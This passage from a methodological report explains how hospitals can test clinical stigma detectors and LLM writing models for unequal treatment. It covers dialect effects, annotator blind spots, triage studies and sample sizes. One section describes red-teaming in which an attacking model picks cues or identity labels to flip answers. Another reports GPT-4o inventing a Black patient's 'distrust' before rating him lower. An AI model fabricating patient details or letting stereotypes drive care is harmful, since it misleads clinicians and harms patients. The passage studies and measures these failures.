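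A better test is to shuffle the group labels ("Asian", "Black" and so on) among the stigmatizing sentences thousands of times and calculate the largest gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. But a small gap proves little when the groups are tiny. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) builds fairness measures from hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, and reports that such measures encourage developers to collect more data.

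Groups become very small when characteristics are combined. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories make 40 combinations. If the characteristics are independent, the whole dataset contains about 11 sentences about Asian women over 75, and a test set contains about two. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. It proposes a measure that needs fewer samples and puts an upper limit on the bias across all combinations.

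### Dialect, language and disability

Chen and colleagues compared groups only by sex, age and race. No study seems to have directly tested stigma detectors on other dialects or languages, or on notes about disabled patients, so the evidence for these comes from related tools.

Dialect matters because clinical notes quote patients, and a detector in a chat may process the patient's own messages. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion detectors on African American Vernacular English. The best models falsely detected anger and disgust more often in this dialect than in general American English, and GPT-4o-mini missed joy about 3.5 to 4 times as often. A tone score could therefore label a patient as hostile because of the dialect's ordinary grammar and vocabulary.

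Changing the cutoff may not remove a gap in false alarms between groups. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than those in standard English at every cutoff. Raising the cutoff only reduces the false alarms for both groups.

Language models that grade text have similar problems. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three small models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. They made most of the test set by machine translation and by software that imitates dialects. The models agreed with the human ratings only 49% of the time on average. Their "dialectal consistency" was 96%, which sounds much better but measures something else:

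consistency = 1 − average of | accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on a dialect |

Suppose a model judges half the statements correctly in standard English and only the other half correctly in a dialect. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so its consistency is 100%, although it judged every statement correctly in one variety and incorrectly in the other. The reported consistency across languages, 99%, is even less informative because it is 1 minus the variance of the accuracies. Accuracies of 40% and 60% would also give 99%. The figures for single languages are more useful. For one model, accuracy on Latvian dialects differed from accuracy on standard Latvian by an average of 14 percentage points.

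A grader can also rank answers correctly in every language and still be unfair. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages*, tested graders on answers with the same meaning in different languages. They found that a high score on choosing the better of two answers does not guarantee neutral scoring. With invented scores, the problem looks like this:

| Draft | English | Spanish |
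|---|---|---|
| Respectful | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Demeaning | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The grader scores the respectful draft higher in both languages. But if the hospital accepts only drafts that score at least 0.7, it will reject the respectful Spanish one. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* reports that a fixed cutoff can lead to large differences in acceptance rates. A hospital should therefore set the cutoff for each language using labeled text in that language.

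Irrelevant cues can affect even stronger graders. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including gender and race, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others, was highly susceptible to several of them. For disability, the clearest example is the older tone scorers that marked sentences down merely for mentioning a disability. New graders should be tested for the same fault.

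### Whose judgment supplies the labels

An error rate is only as reliable as the labels it is calculated from. The three annotators who labeled the sentences Chen and colleagues used agreed almost perfectly, but all three could still have missed something a patient would notice.

*From Context to Care* (Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter, 2025), a commentary on that study, gives the example of a note recording that a patient discussed using tobacco in cultural ceremonies and received advice on the dangers of smoking. The note contains no demeaning words, and many clinicians would consider it good practice. But one could argue that it stigmatizes the patient's beliefs by treating a ceremony as a health risk.

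A fairness test can't detect a blind spot that the annotators share with the detector. Suppose that patients in each of two groups would object to 100 passages:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that patients find demeaning | 100 | 100 |
| Passages that annotators label as demeaning | 100 | 80 |
| Passages that the detector finds | 90 | 72 |
| True positive rate by the annotators' labels | 90% | 90% |
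| True positive rate by the patients' judgment | 90% | 72% |

The test reports no gap, although the detector misses almost three times as many passages that matter to group B.

Patients also disagree about which wording is respectful, so asking them doesn't produce a single correct answer. Haldar and colleagues stress that people disagree within communities as well as between them. For example, some people prefer "autistic person" and others "person with autism". Haldar and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their own backgrounds and assumptions, and work with the communities concerned to decide how a detector should handle these disagreements.

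The right label can also depend on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation models on slurs that members of the targeted group had reclaimed, and the models still tended to treat these uses as hateful. A clinical detector could make the same mistake with a patient's description of themselves, and a rewrite would then replace the patient's own words.

A hospital can keep every annotator's label instead of only the majority label, and calculate the detector's error rates separately for clinicians' and patients' labels. If the detector finds 90% of the language clinicians object to but only 70% of the language patients in one group object to, the hospital can collect more labels from that group next.

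### Comparing care for similar patients

A test of the writing model needs counterfactual pairs and a record of what each draft recommends. It has six steps:

1. Choose cases in which the characteristic should not affect care.
2. Write one version for each group, changing only that characteristic. Check that nothing else becomes impossible, such as a man with a pregnancy test.
3. Give each version to the model in a new session, several times.
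4. Record the decision, such as the drug, the dose, the urgency or the follow-up.
5. Compare the versions of each case with each other, and with repeated runs of the same version.
6. Have clinicians check whether any difference is medically justified.

The fifth step separates unequal treatment from randomness. Suppose a model recommends different painkillers for the man and the woman in 30 of 200 pairs. Given the same record twice, it changes its recommendation in 22 of 200 cases. Only the difference, 8 cases or 4%, suggests an effect of sex. If the man got the stronger drug in 18 of the 30 pairs and the woman in 12, the net difference in his favor is 3%. A coin tossed 30 times gives a split at least that uneven 36% of the time, so 200 pairs would be too few to tell whether the model favors men.

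Comparing decisions avoids the weakness of the study by Hanna and colleagues, which compared the tone of discharge instructions but not the care offered in them.

### Emergency triage

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, tested how urgently models rated patients arriving at an emergency department. They took real records with vital signs, pain level and main complaint, and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial categories. Seven models rated each version from 1 (critical) to 5 (not urgent). The table shows the distance between the group with the most urgent average rating and the group with the least urgent:

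| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.08 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.07 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | not tested |

Unexpectedly, GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt treated Native Hawaiian women as more urgent than white men, giving them an average of 2.38 compared with 3.05 (lower is more urgent). No model ever gave white men the highest priority. Lee and colleagues suggest that training to make models less biased may have overcorrected. Testing only for worse treatment of minorities would miss such a result.

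Neither o3-mini, which reasons before answering, nor Gemini showed statistically significant differences. Llama's differences between racial groups were significant but tiny, at most 0.06 of a level. A statistically significant difference is probably not due to chance, but it may still be too small to matter to a patient.

The large gaps deserve some caution because they are "largest gap" figures and seem to come from small samples. The decimals in the published averages are consistent with about 42 to 65 records for the four plain prompts with the largest gaps, compared with about 190 for Gemini, o3-mini and Llama. If those counts are right, the plain and step-by-step prompts also covered different sets of patients, which may explain part of the improvement. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025.

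### Stereotypes in safety-trained models

In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse to state stereotypes still rely on them. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, 24 sets of words about race, gender, religion, social class, health conditions and types of medicine. Each model received 50 variations of each set.

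In the association test, a model assigned words such as "reliable" and "resistant" to one of two groups. The score is

bias = (share of positive words given to the favored group) + (share of negative words given to the other group) − 1

If a model gives 80% of the positive words to white patients and 80% of the negative ones to Black patients, its score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The average score for race was close to this, at 0.61. The average over all categories was 0.38, where 0 is neutral. For disability, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's standard model scored about 1, the maximum, meaning they gave almost all the negative words to disabled people.

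In the decision test, the model wrote short profiles of two patients, such as one white and one Black, and then decided which was more likely to follow medical advice. About 66% of the decisions matched the stereotype, compared with 50% for a neutral model. In one example, GPT-4o invented a Black patient who had "expressed distrust" and then rated him less likely to follow advice.

This is good evidence of stereotypes but weak evidence about care. The models had to choose, so even a slight preference could produce a high score. The models also wrote the profiles, so the two patients differed in more than race and were not a true counterfactual pair. In a supplementary test with real case reports, changing the demographic label shifted GPT-4o's recommendations in 90% of cases. That test is closer to clinical use, but it covers only one model, which is now old.

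The study also reports that stronger associations predicted discriminatory decisions, but its published odds ratios, 0.055 for gender and 0.166 for race, show the opposite. An odds ratio below 1 means that a stronger association went with lower odds of a stereotyped decision. Jia and colleagues attribute this to safety training that reacts to obvious bias, but an error in coding the direction of one variable would produce the same pattern. Until someone resolves this, a hospital should not rely on an association test instead of testing the model's decisions.

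The team also ran small checks with Chinese prompts and with combined identities such as "Black female". The Chinese results correlated closely with the English ones (coefficients above 0.84), and combined identities appeared to compound the bias.

### Searching for the worst case

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) used red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail. They prepared 415 multiple-choice questions about treatment, urgency and risk. Each of 15 models answered every question five times, and the most common answer served as the reference. Another model was then given the reference answer and chose the change it predicted was most likely to alter that answer. A question counted as a failure if the most common answer changed.

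| Change | Example | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive cue | a senior doctor's opinion | 81.1% |
| Emotion | the patient sounds angry | 24.1% |
| Identity | "patient" becomes "Black patient" | 24.0% |
| Language or style | limited English, or Spanish | 23.9% |

The relevant figure for unequal treatment is 24%. The paper's summary reports that cues altered recommendations in 81% of fairness tests, but that figure is for cognitive cues, which are unrelated to the patient's group. The 24% figure doesn't measure how often an average patient's race or income changes the answer, because the attacking model chose the most promising of 16 labels for each question, and clinicians had selected or written the questions to expose bias.

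The method counted any change of answer, whether it led to better or worse care. Some changes may be sensible. For example, one of the labels was "unhoused patient", and a doctor might reasonably keep someone with no home in the hospital longer. The method is therefore useful for finding cases that clinicians should examine, but it gives a poor estimate of how often patients receive unequal care.

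### A minimum test protocol

A hospital should choose the patient groups before it sees any results. The groups should cover sex, age, race or ethnicity, preferred language, disability, and conditions that attract stigma, such as addiction and mental illness. Patients and staff can add a few combinations where they worry about reliability, such as Black women with chronic pain. The report should list any group too small to test as untested.

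The number of labeled passages determines what the test of the detector can show. For two groups of equal size and a detector that finds 90% of stigmatizing passages in one of them, the approximate figures are:

| Stigmatizing passages per group | Margin of error | Difference the test would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8 points | 22 points |
| 200 | ±4 points | 10 points |
| 690 | ±2 points | 5 points |

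Two hundred stigmatizing notes per group is a reasonable minimum, but if 1 note in 40 is stigmatizing, reviewers would have to read about 8,000 random notes to find that many. Labeling all the flagged notes and a random sample of the others is faster. Suppose a detector flags 500 of a group's 10,000 notes, and 180 of those are stigmatizing. Reviewers then read one in ten of the 9,500 unflagged notes, or 950, and find 4 more. Each of the 4 represents ten notes, so the detector missed about 40, and its true positive rate is about 180 / 220, or 82%.

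That estimate depends heavily on only four notes, so the real number of misses could be anywhere from about 11 to 102, and the true positive rate from 64% to 94%. Reviewers can narrow these ranges by running a second detector of a different kind and reading more of the notes that only the second one flags, as long as they weight each note according to its chance of selection.

The whole protocol might look like this:

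| | Detector | Writing model |
|---|---|---|
| Material | the hospital's own drafts, with labels from clinicians and patients | realistic cases in one version per group |
| Minimum size | 200 stigmatizing and 200 unbiased passages per group | 500 cases, five runs of each version |
| Measures | true and false positive rates for each group, with margins of error | differences in drug, dose, urgency and follow-up, beyond those between identical runs |
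| Check for chance | shuffled group labels | the number of pairs that favor each group |

With 500 cases, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a model that favors one group in 7% of pairs and the other in 3%. The test requires little labeling, so a hospital can include more cases.

The hospital should also decide in advance how large a gap it will accept, for example 5 percentage points. The detector passes only if the whole margin of error around the measured gap lies within that limit. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small enough sample can produce that result for any detector. With a limit of 5 points, even 690 passages per group would be enough only if the real gap were small, so a small hospital may have to pool its data with others.

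Each site still needs a local test even when pooled results are available, because the detectors of Landi and colleagues did much worse on another hospital's notes. The site should label at least a modest sample of its own notes, covering every major type of note and every language it uses. It should repeat both tests whenever the writing model, detector, prompt or cutoff changes. It should also repeat them at regular intervals, because vendors may update a model without notice and the mix of patients changes.
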